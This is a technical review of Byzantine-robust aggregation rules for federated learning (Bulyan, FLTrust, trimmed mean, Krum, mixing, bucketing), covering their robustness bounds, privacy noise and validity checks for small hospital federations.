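|---|---|---|
| Centred clipping | 81–90% | 88–90% |
| Trimmed mean | 68–81% | 83–89% |
| Geometric median | 41–86% | 79–90% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19–69% | 22–87% |

Centred clipping was the most accurate under every attack when the server did not use momentum, though Xiang and colleagues warn that the radius needs careful tuning. Clipping offers little protection if the radius is too large and slows training if it is too small. The right value also changes as updates shrink during training.

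Clipping has a practical advantage when the server must not see individual updates, because a limit can be applied to each client's update without comparing it with the others. Kasyap and colleagues describe several systems that combine secure aggregation with proofs that each update stays within a set limit. They object that these systems rely on the previous round's update as their trusted reference and ignore how the current updates are distributed.

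### Bulyan

Bulyan combines Krum with coordinate-wise trimming. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) introduced it to fix a weakness of rules that compare updates by their total distance. In a large model, small random differences in every parameter add up to a large distance, so an attacker can change a single parameter by that much without its update being farther from the others than an honest one.

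Suppose honest updates have random noise of 0.01 in each of a million parameters. Two honest updates are then about 14 apart. An update that matches the honest average except for an error of 10 in one parameter is also about 14 from every honest update. Krum cannot tell it apart by distance, although the error is a thousand times the normal noise in that parameter. The size of error that can go undetected this way grows with √d, where d is the number of parameters. A coordinate-wise rule would reject the outlier because it compares values one parameter at a time.

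Bulyan therefore works in two stages.

1. The server runs Krum, sets aside the selected update and runs Krum again on the rest, until it has n − 2f updates. (The first stage can also use another robust rule, in which case the server sets aside the update closest to that rule's output.)
2. For each parameter, it finds the median of the selected updates' values and averages the n − 4f values closest to that median.

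The rule requires n ≥ 4f + 3 so that both stages have enough updates. Krum needs at least 2f + 3 updates each time it runs, so the server can select at most n − 2f − 2 updates before too few remain. The second stage needs at least 2f + 1 updates so that those from the f possible attackers are a minority. Both conditions hold only if n − 2f − 2 ≥ 2f + 1, or n ≥ 4f + 3. For f = 2, that means at least 11 clients.

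The seven-client example is therefore too small. Adding four honest clients that send 0.9, 1.15, 1.25 and 1.4 makes 11 and leaves the honest average at 1.18. Krum first selects 1.1, then 1.15, 1.0, 1.2, 1.25 and 0.9. For the seventh selection, only 0.8, 1.4, 1.8 and the two 10s remain. With five updates left, each Krum score covers only one neighbour, so the identical 10s score zero and Krum selects one of them. The second stage excludes this 10 by averaging only the three selected values closest to the median. The median of the seven is 1.15 and the closest values are 1.1, 1.15 and 1.2, so the output is 1.15.

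This happened because the original definition of Bulyan runs Krum two more times than Krum's minimum number of updates allows. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives a version that selects only n − 2f − 2 updates and averages n − 4f − 2 values. In the example, this version stops before selecting a value of ten and also returns 1.15. Anyone comparing two implementations of Bulyan should check which definition each one follows.

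Bulyan gives extra protection but tolerates less than a quarter of the clients being Byzantine, while Krum tolerates almost half. The server also still has to compare every pair of updates. The 2021 paper gives Bulyan the same limit as Krum on random error in the honest updates, which is about 17% of the gradient's length for 11 clients and f = 2.

Bulyan also slows training because it averages so few values. In *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019) proposed a faster variant, multi-Bulyan, and proved that it keeps the stronger form of resilience and trains at (n − f)/n times the speed of averaging, or 82% for 11 clients with f = 2. For a large model, Bulyan or multi-Bulyan is preferable to Krum when the operator can be confident that attackers are few, as in a federation of a dozen or more institutions with verified identities.

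### FLTrust

All the rules so far except centred clipping, which uses a reference point, compare clients only with each other, so they fail once attackers are a majority. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) gives the server an independent standard for comparison. The server collects a small, clean dataset, called the root dataset, and trains on it each round just as a client would. This produces the server's own update u₀, which it uses in three steps.

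1. It gives each client a trust score, tᵢ = max(0, cos(uᵢ, u₀)). The cosine is 1 if the two updates point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Updates that point away from the server's would have a negative cosine, and score zero.
2. It rescales each client's update to the same length as u₀.
3. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores:

F = Σᵢ tᵢ · (‖u₀‖/‖uᵢ‖) · uᵢ / Σᵢ tᵢ.

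For example, let u₀ = (1, 0), and let three clients send (2, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (−10, 0). Their trust scores are 1, 0.6 and 0. After rescaling, the first update becomes (1, 0) and the second is unchanged, so the output is (0.85, 0.30). The large hostile update has no effect because its trust score is 0. The average does not include the server's own update. If no client has a positive score, the formula divides zero by zero, so the server needs a fallback.

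With a single parameter, FLTrust gets no useful information from the clients' updates. All seven updates in the running example are positive, so if the server's own update u₀ is also positive, each gets a score of 1 and is rescaled to equal u₀. If u₀ is 1.1, the output is 1.1. The rule is useful only in models with many parameters, where the clients' directions contain information that the small root dataset lacks.

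Cao and colleagues tested this with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and a root dataset of 100 examples. They also told Krum and the trimmed mean the exact number of attackers. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the error rates were:

| Rule | No attack | Attack designed against medians and trimmed means |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 16% | 81% |
| Krum | 54% | 51% |
| Trimmed mean | 24% | 72% |
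| Coordinate-wise median | 25% | 75% |
| FLTrust | 18% | 20% |

FLTrust also withstood an attack designed against it, with an error rate of 20%. On MNIST, it kept the error at 4% even when 60% of the clients were malicious and colluded. In an MNIST task where clients held different mixes of digits, a model trained on the root dataset alone had an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust, so the clients' updates greatly reduced the error.

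The same experiments show why the server should not treat its own update as a client's update. When Cao and colleagues included it in the average with a score of 1, the attack designed against FLTrust raised the error to 94%. Removing the step that sets negative scores to zero gave an error of 28% even without an attack.

The results depend on the root dataset. It must contain no poisoned examples, and its distribution must not differ too much from that of the clients' combined data. In the main experiments, Cao and colleagues drew it at random from the clients' own clean data, which a real server could not do. They suggest that an operator pay people to label examples, and mention that Google has had employees type on its keyboard to create such data. Collecting clean data is much harder for rare diseases than for digits.

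A biased root dataset can also exclude honest clients, so whoever chooses it has considerable power over the model. For example, if the server's examples come from one hospital, the server's update reflects that hospital's patients. A hospital with very different patients may then get a low or zero trust score, even if its update agrees with those of many other hospitals.

Cao and colleagues proved that FLTrust's final model stays within a fixed distance of the best one for any number of malicious clients. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped error function, which neural networks do not have, and that the root dataset and every client's data come from the same distribution. The bound on the distance grows roughly with √(d/r), where d is the number of model parameters and r is the number of examples in the root dataset. For a million parameters and 100 examples, that factor is 100, so the guarantee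 is weak for a large network. FLTrust has the best support of these rules when most clients could be hostile, but that support is mainly experimental.

### How much privacy noise each rule needs

Someone who studies the published models may be able to tell whether a particular client took part, even without seeing individual updates. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise, so that replacing one client's data barely changes the probability of any result. The noise must be proportional to the rule's sensitivity, which is the furthest one honest client can move the output by changing its update.

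Xiang and colleagues calculated the sensitivity of six rules, assuming that each honest client first shortens its update to a length of at most C. The last column of the table gives the results of their formulas for 1,000 clients with f = 250.

| Rule | Sensitivity | With n = 1,000 and f = 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2C/n | 0.002C |
| Trimmed mean | 2C/(n − 2f) | 0.004C |
| Centred clipping | 2τ/n | 0.002τ |
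| Geometric median | 2C | 2C |
| Krum | 2C | 2C |
| Coordinate-wise median | 2C√d | 200C for 10,000 parameters |

An example with five clients shows where the differences come from. Suppose three send 1 and two send −1, and then one of the three changes to −1. The average moves from 0.2 to −0.2, and the trimmed mean with f = 1 moves from 0.33 to −0.33. Krum and both medians jump from 1 to −1 because they follow the majority, which that one client has changed. Adding clients would not prevent such a jump when the two sides are almost equal.

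The figure for the coordinate-wise median is probably far too high. Xiang and colleagues prove only that its sensitivity is at least 2C. If every update has a length of at most C, no client can send large values for many parameters, and a parameter's median is large only if at least half the clients send values at least that large. The median's length therefore cannot exceed √2 · C, so one client can move it by at most about 2.8C, however many parameters there are. That is still hundreds of times the trimmed mean's sensitivity.

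With 1,000 clients, 800 rounds of training and privacy parameters ε = 10 and δ = 0.0001, Krum would need too much noise to be usable. With the server-side momentum that Xiang and colleagues use, their formula gives a noise standard deviation in every parameter of about 0.015C under the trimmed mean and about 7.3C under Krum, where C is the maximum length of an honest update. Krum's noise in a single parameter would therefore be several times larger than an entire honest update. In their privacy tests, only the trimmed mean and centred clipping produced usable models, and the trimmed mean was consistently more accurate.

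Centred clipping has the lower sensitivity of the two only if its radius is less than n/(n − 2f) times C, which is 2C here. Xiang and colleagues note that the radius people usually choose can be much larger.

The trimmed mean's advantage over Krum is smaller in a small federation. With ten hospitals and f = 2, the trimmed mean has a sensitivity of C/3, a sixth of Krum's, and even the plain average has a sensitivity of C/5. All three rules would need heavy noise to hide one hospital's participation. The calculation also assumes that the server can be trusted to add the specified noise.

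## What the guarantees promise when clients hold different data

Krum's original theorem does not cover clients with different data. Such clients' honest updates differ however large the batches are, and a hostile update can go undetected among them. Newer guarantees use the robustness coefficient, which determines how much error remains after training.

### The robustness coefficient

Allouah and colleagues introduced the measure in 2023. Bareilles and colleagues later defined the coefficient as the smallest number for which the guarantee holds. For an aggregation rule F, it is

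κ = the maximum of ‖F(u₁, …, uₙ) − ū‖² / [(1/(n − f)) · Σᵢ ‖uᵢ − ū‖²].

Here ū is the average update from a group of n − f clients, and the sum runs over that group. The numerator is the squared error, which is the squared distance from the rule's output to ū. The denominator is the group's variance. Because the error is divided by the variance, doubling every update leaves κ unchanged, and a rule can make larger errors for the same κ when honest clients disagree more.

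The maximum covers every possible set of updates and, because the server doesn't know which clients are honest, every group of n − f clients. In the running example, the five honest updates have an average of 1.18 and a variance of 0.114. Krum returns 1.0, so its squared error is 0.032 and the fraction is 0.29. But the server cannot rule out that the clients sending 10 are honest and those sending 0.8 and 1.0 are Byzantine. In that case, the honest average is 4.82, the variance is 17.9, and the same output gives a fraction of 0.81. Krum's κ for seven clients and f = 2 is therefore at least 0.81. The plain average has no finite κ, because one client can move it any distance.

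The square root of κ is easier to interpret than κ because it bounds how far the output can be from the average of the honest updates, measured in their standard deviations. If κ = 4, the bound is two standard deviations.

Papers define such coefficients differently, so their values cannot be compared directly. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) uses unsquared distances and gives the geometric median a coefficient of 2.67 for ten clients and f = 2, which is 7.1 on the squared scale. The trimmed mean's limit is also 2.67, but on the squared scale, so a reader who compared the two papers' values without converting them would wrongly conclude that the guarantees were equally strong.

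### The limit for every rule

No rule can have a coefficient below f/(n − 2f). Allouah and colleagues proved this by constructing a set of updates with two possible explanations. For example, suppose f = 2 and, of ten clients, eight send 0 and two send 1.

- If the eight zeros are the honest updates, they have no variance, so any rule with a finite coefficient must return exactly 0.
- If the two ones and six of the zeros are honest, the honest average is 0.25 and the variance is 0.1875. Returning 0 gives a squared error of 0.0625, which is a third of the variance.

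The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it cannot avoid the error in the second case without breaking the guarantee in the first. The limit rises steeply as f approaches half of n. With ten clients, it is 0.13 for f = 1, 0.33 for f = 2, 0.75 for f = 3 and 2 for f = 4. At f = 5, either of two groups of five clients could be the honest half, so no guarantee is possible.

An operator who raises f as a precaution therefore weakens the best guarantee that any rule could offer.

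### What the bounds say about Krum and Multi-Krum

With their bounds of February 2026, Bareilles and colleagues gave the first proof that Multi-Krum has a finite robustness coefficient, though not its exact value. For m = n − f, the upper bound is

κ ≤ (n − f)/(n − 2f) · [√((n − 2f)/(n − f)) + √(2f/(n − f)) + f/(n − f)]²,

and the lower bound is 4f/(n − 2f) when n > 3f. (Some copies of the paper print the main theorem with ≥ instead of ≤. It is an upper bound, as its proof and the two theorems behind it confirm.) For Krum, they reduced the upper bound from 6 · (n − f)/(n − 2f) to about 5.83 · (n − f)/(n − 2f), and proved a lower bound of (n − 2)/(n − 2f + 2) when n is even.

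The table gives the range that contains each rule's coefficient. The figures for the trimmed mean and the medians come from the formulas of Allouah and colleagues.

| Rule | n = 10, f = 2 | n = 100, f = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | at least 0.33 | at least 0.13 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.33 to 2.7 | 0.13 to 0.84 |
| Multi-Krum, m = n − f | 1.3 to 4.4 | 0.5 to 2.6 |
| Geometric or coordinate-wise median | 1 to 7.1 | 1 to 5.1 |
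| Krum | 1 to 7.8 | 1.2 to 6.6 |

The examples behind the lower bounds show how each rule fails. For Krum, suppose six of ten clients send 0 and four send 1, and two of those sending 0 are Byzantine. The honest clients are evenly split, so their average is 0.5 and their variance is 0.25. Krum returns 0, so its squared error is 0.25 and the ratio of error to variance is 1. The medians also return 0. Two attackers are enough to turn an even split into a majority, and in a larger federation one would be enough, so these coefficients stay near 1 even when attackers are rare.

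Suppose a server uses Multi-Krum with m = 8. Six honest clients send 0, two honest clients send −1, and two Byzantine clients send slightly less than 1. The Byzantine values are slightly closer to the zeros than the −1s are, so Multi-Krum keeps the Byzantine values and drops the −1s. It returns about 0.25, while the honest average is −0.25. The squared error is about 1.3 times the variance of the honest values. An attacker can thus use the rule to remove clients with unusual data and take their places in the average.

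The possible ranges of Krum's and Multi-Krum's coefficients overlap for every n and f, so they do not establish which rule is more robust. For ten clients and f = 2, Krum's coefficient could be 1 and Multi-Krum's 4.4, or Krum's could be 7.8 and Multi-Krum's 1.3. The case for Multi-Krum over Krum therefore still rests on experiments and on the lower noise from averaging.

The bounds do show that neither rule can reach the universal limit of 0.33 with ten clients and f = 2. Multi-Krum has a lower proven limit on the error than Krum, at about 2.1 standard deviations compared with 2.8, and the trimmed mean's is lower still, at 1.6. With 100 clients and f = 10, the trimmed mean's whole range lies below Krum's, so it is provably more robust than Krum by this measure.

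The guarantee for Multi-Krum also depends on m. With ten clients and f = 2, its upper bound is no better than Krum's until m reaches 5. At m = 6, one library's default (n − f − 2), the bound is 6.2. All these Krum and Multi-Krum bounds apply to the variant that ignores the f farthest updates rather than f + 1.

### Why longer training does not remove the error

Allouah and colleagues connected the coefficient to the quality of the final model. Suppose each honest client computes its gradient on all its data, and the server combines the gradients with a rule whose coefficient is at most κ. After T rounds, the server keeps the model for which the combined gradient was smallest. At that model, the gradient g of the honest clients' average error satisfies

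‖g‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4LΔ/T.

G² is the largest variance among the honest clients' gradients at any model, so it measures heterogeneity. L measures how quickly the gradients can change as the model changes, and Δ is the starting error minus its minimum. A perfectly trained model would have g = 0. The second term shrinks as T grows, but the first does not depend on T, so more training cannot remove it. It is zero only if the honest clients' gradients agree or κ is zero.

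With ten clients and f = 2, the proven limits allow a final gradient of up to 5.6G for Krum, 4.2G for Multi-Krum and 3.3G for the trimmed mean. Even for a rule that reached the universal limit, the figure would be about 1.2G. If clients differ greatly, the gradient could already be shorter than these limits before training begins, and the theorem would then not guarantee that training improves the model.

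No algorithm can remove this error entirely. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that every algorithm can be left with a squared gradient of order (f/n) · G², however many gradients the clients compute. This is because the server cannot tell an attacker's unusual update from that of an honest client with specialised data.

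The paper's "mimic" attack exploits this ambiguity. All Byzantine clients copy the update of the same honest client. Every update in the round is then one that an honest client would send, but the copied client counts several times and the others count for less.

The assumption of a fixed G is unrealistic for some simple problems. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and two honest clients have gradients θ and 0. The average is θ/2 and the variance is θ²/4, which grows without limit as θ moves away from zero. *Robust Distributed Learning: Tight Error Bounds and Breakdown Point under Data Heterogeneity* (2023) allows the variance to be as large as G² + B²‖g‖², where g is the average gradient, so clients may disagree more when the average gradient is large. The two-client example fits this bound with G = 0 and B = 1.

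Under this assumption, no algorithm can guarantee a useful result unless

f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

With B = 0, the limit is the familiar one half. With B = 1, it is one third, so a federation of ten hospitals could tolerate three Byzantine members instead of four. In a test where each honest client held images of a single digit, four robust rules all failed when more than a quarter of the clients were Byzantine, even with nearest-neighbour mixing.

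The corresponding theorem leaves an error of κG²/(1 − κB²) and applies only if κB² < 1. It therefore doesn't cover Krum or Multi-Krum with ten clients, f = 2 and B = 1, because κ is at least 1 for both. The factor 1 − κB² also reduces the guaranteed speed of training, so attackers may slow training as well as worsen the result.

The lasting error disappears if G = 0 and B² is small enough for the share of attackers. G is 0 when one model can fit every honest client's data perfectly, because all their gradients are then zero at the optimum. As honest gradients shrink together, an attack stands out more clearly. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that large neural networks usually meet this condition. The argument fails if clients' data conflict, for example if two hospitals label the same kind of scan differently, since no model can then fit both.

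### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues designed nearest-neighbour mixing as an addition to existing robust rules. It makes the updates more alike before the server applies the rule.

1. For each update, it finds the n − f nearest updates, counting the update itself.
2. It replaces the update with the average of that group.
3. It applies Krum, a median, the trimmed mean or another robust rule to the n mixed updates.

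In the running example, each group has five members. For every honest update, the nearest five are the honest ones, even for 1.8, which is 8.2 away from the tens. Averaging each group therefore changes all five honest updates to 1.18. For each 10, the nearest five are the two tens, 1.8, 1.2 and 1.1, so each Byzantine update becomes 4.82. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean with f = 2 then all return 1.18. The plain average would still return 2.22, so a robust rule is still needed.

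The result is this accurate because the attackers' updates are far from the honest ones and never enter an honest client's group. If the attackers send 0.7 instead, mixing changes the honest updates from 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.8 to 0.86, 0.96, 0.96, 0.96 and 1.18, and changes each 0.7 to 0.86. The honest average before mixing is still 1.18. The table compares the results with and without mixing.

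| Rule | Without mixing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.8 | 0.86 or 0.96 (a tie) |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.0 | 0.96 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Mixing helps Krum here, but it makes the median and the trimmed mean slightly worse because it spreads the attackers' values into most of the honest updates.

The theorem promises an improvement only when attackers are a small minority. If a rule has coefficient κ, mixing followed by that rule has a coefficient of at most

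8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1).

With 100 clients and f = 2, mixing reduces Krum's proven limit from 5.9 to 1.1. With ten clients and f = 2, the factor in front is 2, so mixing more than doubles the limit. The factor is below 1 only when n > 9f. Ten hospitals with f = 1 meet that condition, but mixing still would not improve Krum's guarantee.

The case for mixing in small federations therefore rests on experiments. In tests by Allouah and colleagues with 17 clients, four of them Byzantine, mixing improved the worst result of each of the four rules tested, although the theorem did not guarantee a gain. Mixing also compares every pair of updates, so it has the same computing load as Krum and the same conflict with secure aggregation.

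### Bucketing

Bucketing averages updates in random groups, which avoids comparing every pair. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed this procedure.

1. The server shuffles the clients at random.
2. It divides them into buckets of s clients and averages the updates in each bucket.
3. It applies a robust rule to the bucket averages.

Averaging s independent honest updates divides their variance by s. But one Byzantine client contaminates its whole bucket, so the share of bad inputs can also rise by a factor of s.

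Seven clients are too few for bucketing when two are attackers. Buckets of two leave the aggregation rule with four inputs, and six times out of seven the attackers land in different buckets and contaminate half of those inputs. For example, if both attackers send 10 and the buckets are (10, 0.8), (10, 1.0), (1.1, 1.2) and (1.8), the bucket averages are 5.4, 5.5, 1.15 and 1.8, and their median is 3.6. If the attackers share a bucket, the median stays close to the honest average.

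Ten clients with f = 2 form five buckets, of which at most two are contaminated. A median can still work with five inputs, but that is too few for Krum, which needs at least seven when f = 2. An operator who adds bucketing to an existing rule therefore needs to recheck the rule's minimum number of clients against the number of buckets.

Karimireddy and colleagues recommend s = 2. They tested it with 20 clients and no attackers on a version of MNIST in which some digits were much rarer than others. When clients held different digits, the robust rules largely ignored the clients with rare digits.

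| Rule | Accuracy without bucketing | Accuracy with buckets of two |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99% | 99% |
| Krum | 90% | 93% |
| Geometric median | 83% | 97% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80% | 96% |

Bucketing recovered much of the accuracy that honest participants lost under robust rules. But its guarantee holds only on average over the random shuffles, and Allouah and colleagues object that an unlucky shuffle can make a single round much worse. Mixing, by contrast, always gives the same result for the same updates if ties are broken the same way.

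### Client momentum

Client momentum reduces the random noise in each client's updates by averaging them over time. In every round, an honest client takes these steps.

1. It computes a gradient gₜ from a random batch of its data.
2. It combines this with its previous momentum: mₜ = β · mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) · gₜ.
3. It sends mₜ to the server instead of gₜ.

The server applies the robust rule to the clients' momentums. With β = 0.9, a common choice, each client in effect averages about ten recent gradients. If the model changes slowly, the averaging reduces the variance of the noise to about a nineteenth of its original value, which makes it harder for an attacker to disguise malicious updates as noise.

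*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* proved that honest clients' momentums move closer together as training proceeds, but only for clients that draw their data from the same distribution. When the data differ, each client's momentum settles near its own gradient, and the differences between clients remain. Momentum therefore complements mixing and bucketing, which reduce those differences. In the version of the convergence theorem that covers random batches and momentum, the lasting error is still proportional to κG².

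Old gradients also make the momentum lag behind the current model, which complicates the proofs. The method suits hospitals that take part in every round better than phones that join only once or twice, because a phone has no useful history to average. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* avoided the need for client history by having the server do the blending. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) applies the same robustness coefficients to another form of momentum.

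### What the coefficient leaves out

The coefficient limits the distance between the output and the honest average, but the output can still have the wrong direction. For seven clients and f = 2, Krum's proven coefficient is 9.7. With the honest variance of 0.114 from the example, the output must lie within 1.05 of the honest average of 1.18, so it must be positive. If the honest average were 0.5 with the same variance, the output could be anywhere from −0.55 to 1.55, so the guarantee would allow a step that increases the error. Such a step becomes more likely late in training, when the average gradient shrinks but the differences between clients remain. The 2017 property did concern direction, but it relied on much stricter assumptions about noise.

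A small coefficient also does not rule out backdoors, because the formula adds up the error over all parameters and an attacker can concentrate the permitted error in a few of them. In the million-parameter example that showed the need for Bulyan, the honest variance adds up to 100, so even a coefficient of 1 would permit the error of 10 in a single parameter. Karimireddy and colleagues, whose work concerns overall accuracy, describe targeted backdoors in federations with varied data as an open problem.

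Every bound holds only if at most f clients are Byzantine. If f = 2 and three of ten clients attack, the theorems do not apply. If nobody attacks, they still apply, but they compare the output with the average of any eight of the ten honest clients, so the rule need not return the average of all ten. The operator also cannot calculate the error limit from the updates, because the formula uses the variance among honest clients and the operator does not know which clients are honest.

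### When the plain average does better

Robust rules are designed for attackers who can send anything, which makes them too conservative against weaker attacks. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies clients with falsely labeled data that otherwise follow the training program exactly.

Let A be the greatest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and the honest average, and let δ be the share of poisoned clients. The plain average then moves by at most δA, so its lasting squared error is on the order of δ²A². The error of a robust rule depends on ξ, the greatest distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average. The comparison between the two therefore depends on whether poisoned gradients are much farther from the honest average than the most distant honest gradient.

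When clients' data differ enough, such as when each client holds images of only one digit, an honest client is already very far from the average, and false labels do not take a poisoned client much farther. Peng and colleagues proved that A and ξ are then of the same order for softmax regression, a simple classifier. The table shows the resulting errors as multiples of ξ², ignoring constants.

| Rule | Lasting error | δ = 10% | δ = 30% |
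|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | δ² | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Trimmed mean | δ²/(1 − 2δ)² | 0.016 | 0.56 |
| Centred clipping | δ | 0.1 | 0.3 |

They also proved that no algorithm that treats clients alike can achieve an error of lower order than the plain average's in this setting. This result ignores constants, which may differ between rules, so the small gap between the average and the trimmed mean at 10% does not show which is better, though the gap at 30% is more informative.

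Their experiments, in which one of ten clients was poisoned, support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. When each client held a single class, the plain average was the most accurate rule, although the attack still reduced its accuracy. When the clients' data differed less, two robust rules, FABA and LFighter, did best in softmax regression on MNIST, and the average roughly matched them on CIFAR-10. When the clients' data were alike, the average was clearly the worst choice for softmax regression. The comparison did not include Krum or Multi-Krum.

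The average loses its guarantee if even one client writes its own update, because that client can make A as large as it likes.

The same four researchers extended the result in 2026 to networks in which clients exchange models directly, without a server. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* shows that a robust rule's error then depends on which clients are connected. If 10% of all clients are poisoned but an honest client has three neighbours and one of them is poisoned, a third of the models it receives come from poisoned clients. That local share affects the robust rule, while the error of a suitably weighted average depends on the share in the whole network. The average can therefore have the lower error when clients' data differ greatly and connections are sparse, or when poisoned clients cut the honest ones off from each other. The result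 still assumes that attackers can falsify only their labels.

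## Checking the rule against the number and size of clients

The guarantees for robust rules hold only above a minimum number of clients, and many hospital federations are too small to reach it. Before training starts, an operator can use a little arithmetic to check whether the rule is valid for n clients of which f may be Byzantine, whether it reduces to another rule at those values, and whether one client's weight is large enough to control the result.

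In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) applied this check to three of the seven federations in FLamby, a public collection of healthcare datasets, and then measured what happened in training. The seven federations have between two and six clients each, while studies of robust aggregation usually simulate 20 to 100.

| Data | Clients | Largest share of the training data | Smallest share |
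|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 4 hospitals | Cleveland, 40.9% | Switzerland, 6.2% |
| Breast cancer | 6 regions | Northeast, 28.6% | Canada, 4.6% |
| Skin lesions | 6 centres | Centre 0, 53.4% | Centre 5, 1.9% |

The heart disease score is accuracy. The breast cancer score is the percentage of patient pairs whose survival the model ranks in the right order, and the skin lesion score is accuracy averaged over lesion types.

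Malkani carried out 54,214 training runs with eight rules: plain averaging, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, the geometric median and centred clipping. Every client and every pair of clients took a turn as the attacker. Another 30,130 configurations, more than a third of the total, never ran because the rule was invalid for that number of clients.

### Validity by client count

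| Rule | n = 4, f = 1 | n = 6, f = 1 | n = 6, f = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, geometric median, centred clipping | valid | valid | valid |
| Trimmed mean | same as the median | valid | same as the median |
| Krum, Multi-Krum | invalid (needs 5) | valid | invalid (needs 7) |
| Bulyan | invalid (needs 7) | invalid (needs 7) | invalid (needs 11) |

With four hospitals and f = 2, no rule is valid, because half the clients could be Byzantine.

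With four hospitals and f = 1, the trimmed mean averages the middle two values for each parameter, which is also how the median of four numbers is calculated. Malkani compared the two rules in 500 runs, and the results were identical in every run. The rules coincide whenever n − 2f, the number of values left after trimming, is 1 or 2. These are exactly the federations that are too small for Krum, which needs at least 2f + 3 clients. Comparing the trimmed mean with the median in such a federation can't help an operator choose between them.

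"Invalid" here refers to Krum's original definition. The variant that ignores only the f farthest updates has a guarantee whenever n > 2f, but the guarantee is weak in small federations. For four hospitals and f = 1, *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) gives an error bound of three standard deviations of the honest updates. With three honest hospitals, no honest update can be more than about 1.4 standard deviations from their average. The guarantee therefore allows an output farther from that average than any honest update can be.

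Operators cannot rely on their software to catch an invalid setting. Flower Labs' *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum* (2025) contains no check of n against f. If too few clients take part, the program scores each update against one neighbour and continues. Blades, a benchmark suite for attacks and defences, has a check, but it is off by one. According to Blades' *Source code for fedlib.aggregators.multikrum*, the program stops only if 2f + 2 exceeds n, so it accepts four clients with f = 1. The program also squares each distance twice, so each score is a sum of fourth powers of distances, which can change the update it selects.

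Flower's version of Bulyan is stricter. In Flower Labs' *Code source de flwr.serverapp.strategy.bulyan* (2025), the server logs a warning and skips aggregation if it receives fewer than 4f + 3 replies. With f = 1 it needs seven replies, so six hospitals would never produce a combined update.

### Counting the updates that arrive

The n in these conditions is the number of updates in a round, which can be much smaller than the number of enrolled clients. *SWB-DM* (2026) tested rounds with as few as two clients, which leaves Krum almost nothing to rank. The median also failed with two clients, because the version tested returns the smaller of the two values instead of their average, and an attacker who reversed the honest direction usually supplied the smaller value.

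The number of Byzantine clients also varies from round to round. Suppose 10 of 100 clients are Byzantine and the server samples 10 clients per round with f = 2. The sample contains one Byzantine client on average, but it contains three or more in about 6% of rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, the guarantee would not hold in about 60. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) therefore recommends choosing the sample size based on the expected number of Byzantine clients, and finds that enlarging the sample beyond a certain point helps little.

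### When one client's weight controls the result

Weighting clients by sample size adds the risk that one client controls the result, however many others take part. To compute a weighted median, the server sorts the clients' values for a parameter, adds up their weights from the lowest value upwards, and returns the value at which the running total reaches half of all the weight. A client with more than half the weight always supplies that value.

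Suppose the skin-lesion federation trains a model with one parameter. Five centres, which together hold 46.6% of the data, send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.8, and centre 0 sends 3. The five centres have less than half the total weight, so the weighted median is centre 0's value, 3. If centre 0 sends 1,000 instead, the weighted median is 1,000. The unweighted median is 1.15 in both cases.

The weighted geometric median fails for the same reason, since centre 0 outweighs the other five centres combined. Under weighted centred clipping, an honest centre 0 does not determine the result alone, but a hostile one can outweigh the other five at every clipping step.

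This harms the other centres even when everyone is honest. In Malkani's runs without attackers, the weighted median and geometric median took almost the whole model from centre 0. Accuracy for centre 1's patients fell from 74.3% under weighted averaging to 43.1%, and for centre 4's from 48.8% to 33.5%. Centres 1 to 5 gained at most 0.7 points from taking part in the federation.

The next table shows how many points each dataset's score loses when the largest client attacks, beyond what it would lose if that client did not participate.

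| Rule | Skin lesions, unweighted | Skin lesions, weighted | Breast cancer, unweighted | Breast cancer, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 8.5 | 17.6 | 18.8 | 25.8 |
| Median | 3.8 | 25.1 | 3.6 | 7.9 |
| Geometric median | 3.3 | 19.5 | 6.9 | 14.5 |
| Centred clipping | 2.9 | 16.1 | 8.7 | 14.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| Multi-Krum | gain of 2.0 | 1.7 | 5.2 | 7.7 |

On the skin-lesion data, the weighted median suffered more damage than the weighted average, which provides no defence. Centre 0 has 53.4% of the total weight, so it fully determines the weighted median but contributes only 53.4% of the average.

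The weighted trimmed mean and weighted Multi-Krum held up because they discard updates by count and apply weights only to those that remain. (Unweighted Multi-Krum even improved under attack. Once it rejected centre 0's poisoned update, it included centre 3, which it otherwise left out.)

Weighting can make an attack more damaging even when the attacker holds less than half the data. The Northeast holds 28.6% of the breast-cancer data, and using weights inside the median, geometric median or centred clipping multiplied the damage from its attack by between 1.6 and 2.2.

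With f = 2, the operator must check the combined share of the two largest clients. In the breast-cancer federation, that share is 47.5%. Malkani calculated that these two clients could break the weighted geometric median if the server stopped its approximation after ten steps, but not if the server let it converge.

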